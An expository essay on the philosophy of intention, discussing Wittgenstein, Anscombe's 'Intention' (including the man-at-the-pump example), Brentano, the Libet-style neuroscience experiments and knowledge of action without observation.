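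In §645 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein tells someone who thinks an intention is a feeling to remember *quite precisely*. The person then recalls a few thoughts, feelings and movements, and some connections with earlier events, but the "inner experience" of intending seems to vanish, as though someone had changed the focus of a microscope. Even together, these details do not show the intention. In §635, he compares them to a snapshot in which we can make out a hand, part of a face and a hat. The rest is dark, yet we seem to know quite certainly what the whole picture represents.

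*Zettel* §41 turns this into something close to a formal argument:

1. Suppose that my statement "I was going to do it" rests on the thoughts and images I remember. Then another person, if I told him about them, could infer my intention with as much certainty as I have.
2. Often he could not. If I were inferring it from them myself, he could rightly say that my inference was very shaky.
3. So my statement does not rest on them.

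A bare sensation, such as a tickle, would not show that I intended to deceive someone, because I would still need some reason for calling it an intention to deceive. This is a reply to a defender who might say that the other person never gets all my evidence, because I also remember something I cannot put into words. Explicit words would not be enough either, since a man might have said to himself "Now I'll deceive him" without meaning it seriously (§641).

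The same reasoning undermines the analogy between intention and toothache. Someone who relied on a feeling to know what she intends could misidentify the feeling, and would have to say something nobody says, such as "I have the sensation that usually comes before I fetch my camera, so I suppose that is what I intend." Schroeder concludes that an expression of intention does not rest on evidence, and that the agent's authority is part of our concept of intention. This may not be an adequate explanation of her authority. But if the woman does not rely on a feeling when she says what she intends, the ease with which she says it is no reason to believe that the feeling exists.

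If reports of past intentions are not reports of remembered feelings, one may worry that people simply make them up. *Zettel* §8 describes a man who finds himself rummaging in a drawer, wonders why, and answers that he wants to see a certain photograph. Wittgenstein says that the man opened the drawer more or less automatically and interpreted the action afterwards. In the ordinary case, by contrast, a man forgets for a moment what he was after and then remembers how his search connects with what went before. McGinn reads Wittgenstein as holding that we tell people about such intentions to reveal something about ourselves, and that a truthful report of this kind is no different from a true one. This reading goes too far, because a sincere person could be wrong about what the report implies. In §684 Wittgenstein says that a report of what a speaker meant implies something about the past, for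 example that he would have given a certain answer if someone had asked him then.

### Brentano's series and the door

Anscombe returned to the subject twenty years after *Intention* in "Will and Emotion", which she wrote for a conference in Graz on the philosopher Franz Brentano and published in *Grazer Philosophische Studien* in 1978. Brentano (1838–1917) had revived the medieval idea that mental phenomena are directed at objects. He sorted them into three classes: presentations, which put an object before the mind; judgments, which accept or reject it; and a third class that contains both feeling and will. He grouped feeling and will together because he thought that to love, hate or will something is to take it as good or bad. On this view, an act of will is nothing like a toothache, but it is the same basic kind of thing as hope or fear.

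Brentano thought there was nowhere to draw a line between feeling and will. Bayne (2003), in *Emotion and The Will*, quotes the series of mental states Brentano used to support this. It runs from sadness to yearning for the absent good, then to the hope of getting it, the desire to bring it about, the courage to make the attempt and finally the decision to act. The first is plainly a feeling and the last an act of will. Brentano thought they look far apart only until we compare each state with its neighbour, because the transitions are almost imperceptible.

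Anscombe rejects the argument, but first illustrates it with a vivid example. A young person stands outside the door of someone alarming and finally gets up the courage (*Mut*, in Brentano's German) to go in. If he then sees that the swing door is locked, he does not even try to push it. If everything is the same except that he fails to notice the metal tongue of the lock, he still can't open the door, but he will have tried. The second case seems to contain one extra item, the act of will, which goes only slightly beyond the courage. If so, the two are surely the same in kind, and so are all the earlier members of the series.

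The passage is full of conditionals, and the important one is whether anything inner comes between the courage and the push. Bayne reports that Anscombe thought will and emotion as different as washing and soap, and gives some of her reasons. Brentano can construct his series only because he chose an action that takes courage. Someone who opens a door in the ordinary way acts just as voluntarily, without any sadness, yearning or nerving himself from which a series could start. Brentano also admits that although people say "I feel yearning" and "I feel hope", nobody would say he *feels* a decision. Anscombe thought this admission was embarrassing for him. Small steps would prove little in any case, since red and yellow are different colors even though one can go from one to the other through shades of orange without finding a sharp boundary.

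She also objects to the view that a prior decision is what makes an action voluntary. Bayne illustrates this with an imaginary exchange between her and Brentano. You decide to go into a swimming pool headfirst, and at that moment someone pushes you in headfirst. You made the decision, and what you decided on happened, but you did not go in voluntarily.

Bayne thinks Anscombe has changed Brentano's series. Brentano's series ends with a decision, which is a mental act, whereas Anscombe's ends with an attempt to push a door. Her attempt cannot fit between the courage and the decision, because nobody first tries to do something and then decides to do it. Bayne also defends Brentano's choice of example. We notice the will mainly when it meets resistance, which is why William James, the American psychologist, wrote about getting out of bed on a cold morning. Brentano therefore sensibly chose a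 case in which there was something to notice.

The first criticism seems right about the text, but it does not support the view that intentions are feelings. If the series ends with a decision, its last member is the one that, by Brentano's own account, nobody feels. The second criticism explains why Brentano picked a reluctant action but gives no reason to think that easy actions are similar. Bayne does not accept the argument from the series either. Someone who sees that the door is latched may decide only to *try* to open it. Bayne argues that the series cannot put this decision in the same class as a decision to open the door, since no series includes both.

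Brentano's classification might survive without the series. The philosopher Kriegel has defended Brentano's accounts of will and emotion, and finds them strikingly plausible. Intending something might, for instance, always involve taking it to be good in some way. But one can take something to be good without feeling anything at the time, so this would give intentions something in common with love and hope without making an intention something felt.

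### The experience of acting

Some philosophers accept most of this and still think that consciousness has a larger part in action than Wittgenstein allowed. In §621 he supposes that I raise my arm, takes away the arm's going up, and asks what remains. He probably meant the question as a trap. John Searle answers in *Intentionality* (1983) that an experience of acting remains. Searle relies on a case from William James, in which a patient with no feeling in his arm shuts his eyes, and someone holds the arm down and tells him to raise it. When the patient opens his eyes, he is surprised that the arm has not moved. According to Searle, he still had the experience of raising it.

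Wittgenstein describes a similar case in §624, where a person in a laboratory, under the influence of an electric current, wrongly says with his eyes shut that he is moving his arm up and down. Wittgenstein invites the reader to move an arm with eyes shut and then try to believe that the arm is still and that only the muscles and joints feel odd. Schroeder takes the failure of this attempt to show that our certainty does not rest on the sensations, because if it did, we should be able to take the possibility of error seriously. This inference is not conclusive, because people find it just as hard to doubt that there is a table in front of them, and that certainty presumably does have something to do with what they see.

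Searle's reply threatens the arguments about intention less than it seems to. He holds that when the intention in an action is conscious, it is the experience of acting, but he allows that the intention can be present without the experience. He also does not suppose that an intention to do something next Saturday comes with an experience of acting.

Sundström (2005), in *Wittgenstein, Consciousness, and the Mind*, makes a more careful objection. He agrees that no particular sensation, image or feeling is necessary for any of the things Wittgenstein discusses, including comparing, reading and intending, but he thinks some other conscious state might be. In his main example, someone absorbed in comparing two colours is attending to the colours and not to herself. If you ask what she is doing, she can say "comparing these" without further prompting, though she may need prompting to realise that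 she is also frowning. Sundström calls her awareness of what she is doing "focal action awareness". He argues that she had it before she was asked, because when she answers absent-mindedly, still absorbed in the colours, nothing suggests that she has only just discovered what she was doing.

Sundström acknowledges that it is disputed whether this awareness is conscious in the way that pain is. Michael Tye, for example, holds that there is something it is *like* to have a sensation, feeling or image, but not any other mental state. But Sundström is right that "no feeling is necessary" does not imply "nothing conscious is necessary", though some of Wittgenstein's admirers have written as if it did. However, he describes awareness *that* one is doing a certain thing. Anscombe also thought that people normally know what they are doing intentionally, and she would not have called that knowledge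 a feeling. His suggestion is also difficult to extend from comparing to intending in general, since a person who intends to do something on Saturday still intends to do it while she is asleep on Thursday.

### Timing the urge to move

In the early 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet seemed to have timed an intention, which Wittgenstein's remarks suggest cannot be done. Libet and three colleagues published the experiment in 1983 as *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*. Participants watched a spot of light circle a dial once every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it. The researchers told them not to plan ahead but to let the urge come by itself. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. During the task, electrodes recorded muscle activity and the readiness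 potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that precedes voluntary movements and becomes visible when researchers average many trials (40 in each of Libet's series).

Participants placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle activity, or about a second before it in series where people reported some planning. In control trials, participants timed a touch on the skin and tended to place it about 50 milliseconds too early, so the corrected figure for the urge is nearer 150 milliseconds. Libet concluded that the brain begins to initiate a voluntary act well before the person is aware of wanting to perform it.

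Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene offered a different interpretation of the readiness potential in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012). In their model, activity x builds up from a weak constant input I, leaks away at a rate k, and fluctuates at random:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

The input alone brings x to a level somewhat below the threshold for moving, so when someone moves depends largely on when noise pushes x over it. If researchers line up many trials by the moment of movement and average them, they will see a gradual rise, because the noise must have been drifting upwards just before each crossing. The person need not have decided anything when the rise appears to begin. To test the model, the researchers interrupted the waiting participants with clicks at random times and asked them to move as fast as they could after each one. The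 fastest responses tended to follow a slow build-up that had started before the click, as one would expect if activity had by chance been close to the threshold.

Two other studies bear on what Libet measured. In *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019), Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. When the choice made no difference to the money each charity received, a readiness potential preceded the button press. When the choice settled which charity would get a $1,000 donation, the readiness potential was absent or much weaker. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (2009), Banks and Isham played a beep up to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. Since the beep came after the decision, their reports cannot have been based solely on observing an inner event.

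Schurger uses his model to dispute when the brain commits to moving. Whether Libet's participants timed an intention at all matters more to the question of what an intention is. The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued that they may have timed only an urge, and that Libet switched too freely between "urge", "wanting", "decision" and "intention". The participants had agreed to flex their wrists before the session started. If someone had asked one of them whether he intended to move his hand in the next minute, he could have said yes without feeling any urge to move it. Some participants also reported urges that they did not act on.

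So the experiment can be read as another illustration of the first argument, with the urge in place of the held breath. People can time an urge with a clock because an urge has, roughly, genuine duration. A defender of Libet can plausibly reply that an intention to move *now* is different from the general intention to take part, and must start before the movement. But the design does not show that this intention started when the participants felt the urge, and Mole's example of the telephone number shows that a state can start at a definite time without any feeling to mark it.

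### Inner states that nobody feels

The arguments make a good case that no feeling is necessary or sufficient for intending something, but they don't rule out that an intention is some other kind of inner state. The woman may believe for years that her sister lives in Leeds without feeling anything about it, and many philosophers think of that belief as a state of her mind or brain that helps to explain what she does. They can say the same of her intention to fetch the camera. The points about missing feelings, spot checks and scanty memories don't count against this view, because it doesn't depend on her being able to observe the state.

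A few of Wittgenstein's remarks are aimed more widely. In *Zettel* §36 he asks whether someone who could look inside you would have seen what you were going to say. If you had written your intention on a slip of paper, he says, no one could have learned it more reliably than by reading the slip. He is probably right, but it doesn't follow that there was nothing inside you to find. In §48 he considers a brake that does not work. It is still a brake because someone meant it to act as one, but he says that when we ask *whose* intention this was, we lose sight of intention as a state of the soul. He adds that a government can have an intention that no human being has. This is suggestive, but one could reply that governments have intentions only because their officials do, or that we are stretching the word "intention".

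Wittgenstein was also more cautious about causes than some of his followers. In §632 of the *Investigations*, he imagines a man who announces that he is going to take two powders and then takes them. Wittgenstein declines to say that the announcement caused the action, but he adds in brackets that a physiological investigation could perhaps settle this. Anscombe is bolder in §19 of *Intention*, where she denies that calling an action intentional adds anything that was attached to it at the time, whether or not anyone could feel it. Speaks lists this as the claim that no "extra features" accompany intentional actions. She therefore needs another account of what makes an action intentional, and hers begins with a question that we can ask the agent.

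## The question "Why?" and the descriptions under which an action is intended

When someone on the stairs asks the woman why she is going up, she can say "To fetch my camera." In §5 Anscombe proposes that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives the person's reason for acting. She recognizes that this could be circular, because asking which sense of "Why?" she means amounts to asking what a reason for acting is, and she has not yet said what acting is.

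"Why?" also has senses in which the answer gives evidence or a cause rather than a reason for acting, and Speaks gives examples of all three. If you ask why someone says the cafeteria is serving french fries, he may give evidence, such as a sign he saw. If you ask why the lights went out, the answer may be a cause, such as a blown fuse. If you ask why a man suddenly left a lecture and are told that he needed more coffee, that is his reason for leaving.

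It is hard to say in general what separates the coffee example from the fuse example. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man knocks a cup off a table and explains that he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped. He isn't offering evidence that the cup was going to fall, but we would hardly call the face his reason for knocking it over. A reason can also lie in the past, as when a killer explains his act by saying "He killed my father", so we can't distinguish reasons from causes just by whether they come before the action.

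### Replies that refuse the question

Anscombe tries to avoid the circularity by starting with replies that show the question "Why?" does not apply. The simplest is "I didn't know I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines spraying his lawn with what he takes to be weed killer. A neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer on it, and he can only answer, "This is grass killer?" If she had asked why he was spraying the lawn, he could have said that he wanted to kill the weeds. So he is intentionally spraying the lawn, but not intentionally spraying it with grass killer.

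In §6, Anscombe gives the example of a man sawing a plank. The plank is oak and belongs to Smith, but the man may know neither of these things. She points out that sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act, which he knows about under one description and not under the other. She also notes that we can't always accept a claim of ignorance. If the man said he didn't know he was sawing a plank, we would wonder what he could mean, and might decide that he had never learned the word "plank".

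People can also refuse the question by saying that a movement was involuntary. Anscombe can't just accept this reply, because "involuntary" needs explaining as much as "intentional" does. So she picks out some involuntary movements without presupposing the distinction. Her example is the jerk the whole body sometimes gives as one falls asleep. The sleeper knows without looking that he jerked, but he has no such knowledge of what caused it.

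The startled man is harder to classify, because he does know what made him jump. Anscombe calls the face at the window a *mental cause*. A person describes a mental cause when he tells us what he saw, heard, felt or thought that led up to his action or feeling. It can be an event outside his mind, such as a knock on the door, but he must have been aware of it.

An avenger can also point to something that came before his action, but according to Anscombe, his answer involves ideas of good and harm. He thinks of the killing of his father as bad and of his own act as doing harm in return. If he finds out that he has killed the wrong man, he must admit that he did not have the reason he thought he had. The man startled by a face has nothing to take back if he finds out that it was only a reflection, because it still made him jump. Anscombe calls other motives, such as friendship or love of truth,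 interpretative. Citing one of these puts the action in a certain light without mentioning any particular past event.

Anscombe admits in §15 that the boundary between mental causes and reasons is not sharp. Someone who puts a thing down "because he told me to" may have been startled by a shout, or may have thought about the order and decided to obey it. The more the person thought about what the order meant, the more inclined we are to call it a reason. Singh takes Anscombe to hold that reasons are not causes at all, whereas Speaks takes her to claim only that some reasons are not *mental* causes. Speaks's reading seems closer to what she says in these sections.

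### "For no particular reason"

If someone asks the doodler why she is drawing on her napkin, she may answer "No particular reason." On Anscombe's account, the doodler has still accepted the question. In §17 Anscombe compares it to the question of how much money I have in my pocket, which I can properly answer with "None". The doodler would refuse the question if she said "Was I drawing?"

The comparison is imperfect because zero is an amount of money, but "no reason" is not a kind of reason. One could therefore say that the doodler is correcting the questioner's assumption that she had a reason. But her answer still differs from the sleeper's, because she knows what she is doing, understands that the question is about her reasons, and could have had a reason. Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, people can act intentionally without acting for a reason, though he adds that not everyone reads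 her this way.

The answer "for no particular reason" doesn't always make sense. In §18 Anscombe imagines someone who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof and gives this answer when asked why. His words are intelligible, but we can't understand him unless he is joking. We accept the same answer for a doodle because doodling takes little trouble and fits easily into an ordinary day.

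Speaks argues that Anscombe's attempt to distinguish intentional actions from others fails. He restates it as two conditions: the agent knows, without observation, both what she is doing and what causes her to do it. He objects that a self-deceived person can act intentionally while being wrong about why, and that a dizzy person may feel both that he is falling and that the dizziness is making him fall, though he isn't falling intentionally.

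These cases count more against the restatement than against Anscombe. If a man says that he visits his rich aunt out of affection, when he is really after her money, the question "Why?" applies to his visits and he has answered it falsely. The dizzy man belongs with the man who jumped at the face. Anscombe says in her summary in §16, which Holton quotes, that some involuntary actions also have mental causes, so an agent's knowledge of the cause is not enough to make an action intentional. But Speaks is right that she has given us ways of recognising intentional actions, and that what makes them intentional is a further question.

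### The man at the pump

In §23 Anscombe asks whether an intentional action has any one description that is *the* description of it. She imagines a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a poison that builds up slowly and has no noticeable effects until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are the leaders of a great state and their families. The leaders are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has worked out that if they die, good men will come to power and govern well. He has told the man at the pump about both the poison and the plan.

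Meanwhile the man's arm goes up and down. His muscles contract and relax, and his nerve fibres generate certain substances. His moving arm casts a shadow on a rockery, where from one position a face seems to be peering out. The pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. He is also earning his wages and wearing out the soles of his shoes. These are all true descriptions of what he is doing, and we could add more.

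Anscombe had already remarked in §4 that we ignore most such descriptions without effort. A witness in court would say that he saw a man pumping, and would not think of describing how the man was affecting the acoustics of the place. The question "Why?" explains this selection. Suppose that the man has joined the plot and is willing to be frank with us:

| What he is doing | His answer to "Why are you doing that?" | Intentional? |
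|---|---|---|
| Moving his arm up and down | "I'm pumping." | Yes |
| Pumping | "To fill the tank." | Yes |
| Filling the tank | "To poison the people in the house." | Yes |
| Poisoning them | "So that better men can take over." | Yes |
| Contracting certain muscles | "I suppose I must be." | No |
| Making a face appear on the rockery | "Am I?" | No |
| Making the pump click in a rhythm | "I know, but it always does that." | No |

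The last three answers show what the man does not intend, and that ignorance is only one reason an action may not be intended under a description. *Anscombe's Intention*, an online teaching essay from Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, has him reply that he didn't realise he was contracting his muscles. Even if he were a doctor who knew exactly which muscles he was using, Anscombe would still exclude the description if he knew this only by inference from anatomy. Hearing the clicking doesn't make it intended either, since people notice many effects of what they do without aiming at them.

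The clicking would be intentional if he gave a different answer, such as that he was beating out a tune with the pump for fun. His arm could move in the same way, but he would now be doing two things intentionally by moving it. The tune would not help to poison anyone, so it would belong to a separate series of descriptions that begins with the same arm movements.

### One action, four descriptions

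In §26 Anscombe labels the first four descriptions in the table A to D and asks whether the man performs four actions or one. She answers that he performs one. Moving his arm with his hand on the pump handle *is* pumping, because the pump works. It is also filling the tank, because the pipe leads there, and poisoning the household, because the water is poisoned. Each description depends on more of the circumstances than the one before.

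We can therefore say that he has four intentions, since he acts intentionally under each description, or that he has one, the intention *with which* he does all the rest. Anscombe says that this last intention swallows up the earlier ones. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can skip the steps in between and say "To poison them." He can give those steps if we ask how he is doing it.

Other philosophers count several actions, partly because of a puzzle about time that Anscombe herself raises in §24. The man pumps today, but the people in the house go on drinking the water for weeks, and on some of those days he may be doing nothing relevant, so it is unclear when he poisons them. She replies that we should not look for an event of poisoning hidden in the pumping, because everything that happens at the pump could also happen if the water were clean, even the man happily picturing the household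 lying dead. The difference between poisoning the household and only pumping water seems to lie in the circumstances. In "Under a Description" (1979), she recalls people asking her what *the* action is that has all these descriptions. She answered that one can give any of the descriptions.

The circumstances need not lie in the future. Millgram quotes a later example of Anscombe's in which she puts ink on paper, and in doing so signs her name, joins a petition to the governor and keeps a promise to some conspirators that she would sign. In that setting, signing is joining the petition, so she does not have to wait for a later result. The petition is part of a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation. If she said "I am only keeping a promise", that would be true, but it would leave out much of what she is doing.

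The series also stops at some point. When the man says that he is pumping to fill the tank, we can normally say that he *is* filling the tank. But when he says that he is poisoning the leaders so that the people will have a good life, we can't yet say that he is giving them a good life, only that he hopes this will result. Anscombe calls this a break in the series. She does not think it is sharp, since we can say "She is making tea" almost as well as "She is putting the kettle on in order to make tea." But the less we can take a result for granted, the more we need "in order to".

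Millgram puts the break between the change of regime and the utopia, arguing that the man has no working idea of how new leaders would bring about a good life for everyone. That seems one step too late. The man can pump and poison, but other people have to take power, and Anscombe's own list ends with the poisoning.

### What he accepts and what he declares

A person can claim to be acting for almost any purpose, so Anscombe needs a way to rule some claims out. Her test in §22 is that an agent who accepts "If you do P, Q won't happen" cannot be doing P in order that Q.

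Suppose somebody tells the man at the pump that the leaders have left for good and nobody will ever drink from the tank. If he believes this and keeps pumping, he is no longer pumping in order to poison them, whatever he says. He may be pumping for his wages or for the exercise. If he doesn't believe it, he may still intend to poison them, even though the house is empty. The same is true if he thinks they could come back, because then he hasn't accepted that his pumping won't poison them.

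The test can only rule out purposes, so passing it isn't enough to show that he has an intention. For example, he accepts that his pumping will wear out his shoes, but he isn't pumping in order to wear them out. Other people can still use the test to challenge what he says about his purposes, by checking it against what he admits about the world.

In section 25, a pumper is asked why he filled the tank with poisoned water, and he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe thinks that if this is true, he did not poison the household intentionally. He filled the tank intentionally, and he knew that the water was poisoned, but he has no answer of the right kind to "Why are you poisoning them?" She does not think that this clears him of murder, because she treats his guilt for the deaths as a separate question from whether he intended them.

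This verdict seems to let the indifferent man choose a respectable intention by saying to himself, "All I'm doing is earning my living", an idea Anscombe calls "obvious bosh". He and the willing poisoner move their arms in the same way and know the same facts, so it looks as if only their thoughts can distinguish them, and as if an inner act of intending settles what each man intends. Anscombe met the idea elsewhere too. Millgram cites her later remarks about people who pass off bribes to a politician as gifts made out of friendship.

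Her answer is to look at what else would have to be true:

- Pumping really must be his usual job.
- He must not do anything outside the job that helps the poisoning along, unless he can explain it. If he calls one of the residents away just as she is about to notice something odd about the water, we will want to know why.
- The poisoner must not have hired him to do it. If he knows that he is being paid to pump poisoned water, then pumping poisoned water is how he earns the money. He can say that he doesn't care what happens to the household, but he can't say that he only meant to pump water, unless he was secretly cheating his employer, for instance by adding an antidote.

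Anscombe's general rule is that if someone does something as a means to his end, he cannot disown the intention of doing it. This applies rather directly to Truman's order to drop the bombs.

Anscombe concedes that these checks cannot always settle what someone intends. A man whose job really is pumping may do nothing unusual, and only he can then say whether he wanted the household dead. An opponent can reasonably reply that, in this case, the difference between intending to poison them and just doing his job is in his mind. I think she can accept this much, since she never denied that people have private thoughts and wishes. She denies that he can make that difference by announcing what he intends, even to himself. We believe the indifferent man's account only because it fits the rest of what he does.

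### Where the questions come to an end

In §§37–40 Anscombe argues that a series of "What for?" questions ends when the agent describes what he wants as desirable in some way, which she calls giving a desirability characterisation. In her example, someone says "I want a saucer of mud." We would probably ask what for. If he said he didn't want it for anything, we might try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he enjoys the feel of it, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejected every suggestion of this kind, we wouldn't understand what he meant by saying that he wants it.

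Millgram explains the difference between a further aim and a desirability characterisation with the example of a queue at an amusement park. He is standing in line to buy a ticket so that he can ride the roller coaster, and he wants to ride it because it is fun. Fun is the point of the whole outing, not one more thing he does by riding. Someone who asked what he wanted fun *for* would not have understood him. One can still ask what is fun about the ride, and he can answer that it is thrilling and explain what sort of thrill it is.

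On Millgram's reading, the pumper's utopia, like the fun, describes what the agent sees in what he is doing. This is plausible, though a good life for all the people is also a state of affairs that the pumper hopes will come about. It can be both, since he may want the new government as a means to a good life for everyone and also see that good life as what makes the plan attractive.

The characterisation does not have to be morally good. In §38 Anscombe imagines a Nazi who thinks it fitting for a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Once he has said this, there is no point in asking further what he is killing them for, though there is every reason to attack his idea of what is fitting. In §39 she discusses Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good." We can ask him what is good about evil, and he could answer that it keeps his will from submitting to anyone. People call many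 different things good, and Anscombe doesn't think there is any one of them that everyone has to want.

In §40 she compares this with the relation between judgment and truth. To judge something is to take it to be true, but people often judge falsely. Similarly, to want something is to see some good in it, and people are often wrong about what is good. The requirement is therefore modest, but it may not hold for every action. Someone who pulls at a loose thread, knowing he will spoil his sweater, might say only that he felt like it. Anscombe's remarks about doing things for no particular reason allow for such a person, provided he is not like the man with the green books.

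### Does "intentional" name an extra feature?

Anscombe's method finds out what the pumper intends from his answers, his surroundings and the rest of what he does. But it may still be true that something in him makes these answers correct. In §19, before she introduces the pump, she tries to show that no extra feature present at the time makes an action intentional. She uses the example of a man picking up a hammer. He contracts various muscles in doing so, and she calls these contractions *preintentional*, because contracting them is not normally what he intentionally does. The argument then goes roughly like this:

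1. Suppose that an action is intentional because a feature, I, accompanies the preintentional movement.
2. An action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. So I must settle which descriptions these are.
3. Nothing about the man taken by himself, at the moment when he contracts his muscles, can settle this. As far as he alone is concerned, it could be any description at all.
4. So it would be a happy accident if the I that occurred in him ever suited what he was actually doing.
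5. This is absurd, so there is no such feature.

Millgram illustrates the absurdity with someone who is making a salad and doesn't know there is soap on the chopping board. He intends to chop vegetables and does not intend to put soap in the salad. If his intention were something we could attach from outside, we could attach a different one, and then his chopping might be part of his commute to work or his way of joining the army.

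The third step is the weak one. Speaks thinks it holds for purely physical features of the agent, such as the state of his muscles. But a movement might count as an intentional wave because an intention to greet someone caused it in the right way. That intention is already *about* greeting, so it is not obvious that its connection with waving is an accident.

Anscombe considers a reply of this kind, that some mechanism might let the man's knowledge of his situation produce the appropriate I. She objects that he may not even be aware of contracting his muscles, in which case he can't be working out what the contractions will lead to. If he has instead noticed that a certain I is usually followed by the right result, and calls it up for that reason, then calling it up is an intentional action and needs an I of its own. Both objections work against a man who has to match intentions to his own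 muscles. But the man with the hammer doesn't need to know about his muscles. He can see the hammer, knows where his hand is and wants to knock in a nail, and all of this could shape what he intends without any matching.

Millgram makes this reply on behalf of Michael Bratman, a philosopher who treats intentions as states of mind that direct conduct. On this view, a state can direct an action only if it fits what the agent has already done, what he can do next and what he believes about his surroundings. Someone chopping vegetables at home can't be guiding his journey to work, so the absurd combinations don't arise. Millgram thinks that Bratman would "remain unmoved" by §19 taken alone, and that seems right.

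Vogler (2016), in *Nothing Added*, takes the section more seriously. On her reading, Anscombe wants us to understand what it is to have a mind to do something by looking at people deliberately doing things, whereas most philosophers start with the mind and work outwards. If §19 succeeds, it counts against all such "mind-first" accounts. Millgram quotes her diagnosis that these accounts leave out the *order* of the descriptions under which an action is intentional. The four descriptions under which the pumper acts intentionally are ordered, because he pumps to fill the tank and fills the tank to poison the household. A feature added to the movement of his arm would have to account for that order as well.

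A defender of Bratman can answer that the order is in the content of the intention. The man intends to poison the household *by* filling the tank, and to fill it *by* pumping. Millgram admits that Vogler's point won't move someone who gives this answer. He thinks it works better as a point about what explains what, which fits his view that for Anscombe the intention is the form of the action, whatever produces it. McGinn, following Wiseman, makes a similar point in terms of language, that to call an action intentional is to describe it in a certain form, and that the order belongs to that form.

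These readings make §19 more interesting, but they do not refute the view that an intention is a guiding state. One can still ask what produces the order, and a state that represents it is a good candidate. The argument does succeed against a simpler view, on which an intention is something added to a bodily movement that makes it an action. It also shows that Bratman's side has to say what a state is an intention to do in order to say which state is guiding the man's arm. They would do this by listing pumping, filling the tank and poisoning the household in the order in which he gave them when we asked him why.

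## How agents know what they are doing

If the woman on the stairs doesn't rely on a feeling to know what she is doing, something else must explain why her answer usually counts for more than her husband's. Early in *Intention*, Anscombe says that people know what they are intentionally doing *without observation*, and much later she calls this knowledge *practical*. In *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, Schwenkler complains that readers have concentrated on the first description, which is purely negative, although the second explains more.

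### Knowing where one's limbs are

In §8 Anscombe introduces knowledge without observation with an example that doesn't involve intention. A man usually knows whether his knee is bent, even when it is under a table. Nothing shows him that it is bent, and he doesn't rely on a tingle as a sign. Anscombe allows that a person is observing something when they use "separately describable sensations" as a criterion for saying it. A tingle is separately describable because he could say what it is like without mentioning the position of his knee. But "the feeling of my knee being bent" only mentions the position again, and doesn't name a separate sensation he could use to tell that his knee is bent.

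*Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces the idea to remarks that Wittgenstein wrote after 1945. In one, he lets his index finger swing gently back and forth. He feels almost nothing, perhaps a slight tension in the fingertip, yet he can describe the movement exactly. The tension seems far too faint to explain how he knows the movement so precisely.

Anscombe calls a man's awareness of the position of his limbs *knowledge* because he can be wrong about it. He may say that his legs are crossed when a friend can see that they aren't. She would say that he can say where he feels a pain, but not that he knows where, because she sees no contrast there between knowing and merely thinking that one knows. Many people would resist this restriction on the word "know". Under this restriction, an agent's statement about what she is doing can express knowledge only if it is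 open to correction.

In his lecture notes, Holton questions the criterion. Many people count proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are and how they are moving, as a form of perception, and Holton asks why it isn't then a form of observation. He also wonders whether it really comes without sensation. Finally, he asks whether the criterion works even for sight. People with blindsight have lost part of their visual field through brain damage, but can often guess correctly what is there while insisting that they see nothing. They have no visual sensation to describe, although their information comes through their eyes.

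The philosopher Yin Wenqi answers the last question on Anscombe's behalf by saying that we do have sensations of position, but they don't serve as clues because we don't usually work out our posture by first identifying them. That seems a fair defence of §8, and it could hold even if our knowledge of our own bodies is a special form of perception, as *Bodily Self-Knowledge as a Special Form of Perception* maintains. Blindsight is harder for Anscombe's criterion to handle. If observing something requires separately describable sensations, the patient's guesses do not rest on observation. That is hard to accept, because covering his eyes would put an end to them. So the criterion does not give a general account of observation. Anscombe can still say that the man at the table does not infer the position of his knee from anything else he notices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's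 *Action* reports wide agreement that "without observation" means at least this much.

### The man who lost his body

Holton (2025) includes a television documentary, *The Man Who Lost His Body*, in the secondary material on *Part II Wittgenstein & His Successors*, the web page for a course on Anscombe. The documentary is about Ian Waterman, known in research papers as IW. When he was nineteen, a viral infection destroyed the nerve fibres that gave him his sense of movement, position and light touch from the neck down. He could still feel pain and temperature, and his motor nerves still worked, but at first he could not make any controlled movement. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he learned to move again by watching his limbs, imagining where they should be and planning every action in advance. He has to concentrate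 even to sit, and a head cold can send him to bed because he can't think well enough to move.

His case shows that §8 leaves out the role of bodily signals. If a man stops knowing where his knee is when certain nerves fail, his knowledge depended on signals from the knee all along, whether or not he used them as evidence. Anscombe's claim that "nothing shews him" the position of his limbs is true only if it means that nothing he notices shows him.

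The case also separates knowing where one's limbs are from knowing what one is doing, which normally go together. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes an experiment in which Waterman repeatedly bent and straightened his wrist without being able to see it. As long as his hand touched nothing, he appeared to have no awareness of its position or movement. Yet he could presumably have said that he was bending and straightening his wrist, since that was what he had set out to do. If so, his knowledge of what he was doing did not come from a sense of where his hand was. Knowing the position of one's limbs is then only an example of knowledge without observation, and does not explain how agents know their own actions.

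Admittedly, Waterman would have said the same thing if a researcher had quietly held his wrist still, and he would have been wrong. That is why he normally watches what he is doing. In a passage quoted in Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, Anscombe calls observation "merely an aid, as the eyes are an aid in writing". A person who shuts her eyes while writing may let her words run off the line, but she doesn't need her eyes to know which words she is writing. "Merely" is a strange word to use about Waterman, who depends on his sight for almost everything, but he needs sight to get his hand to the cup, not to know that he was reaching for the cup rather than the spoon beside it.

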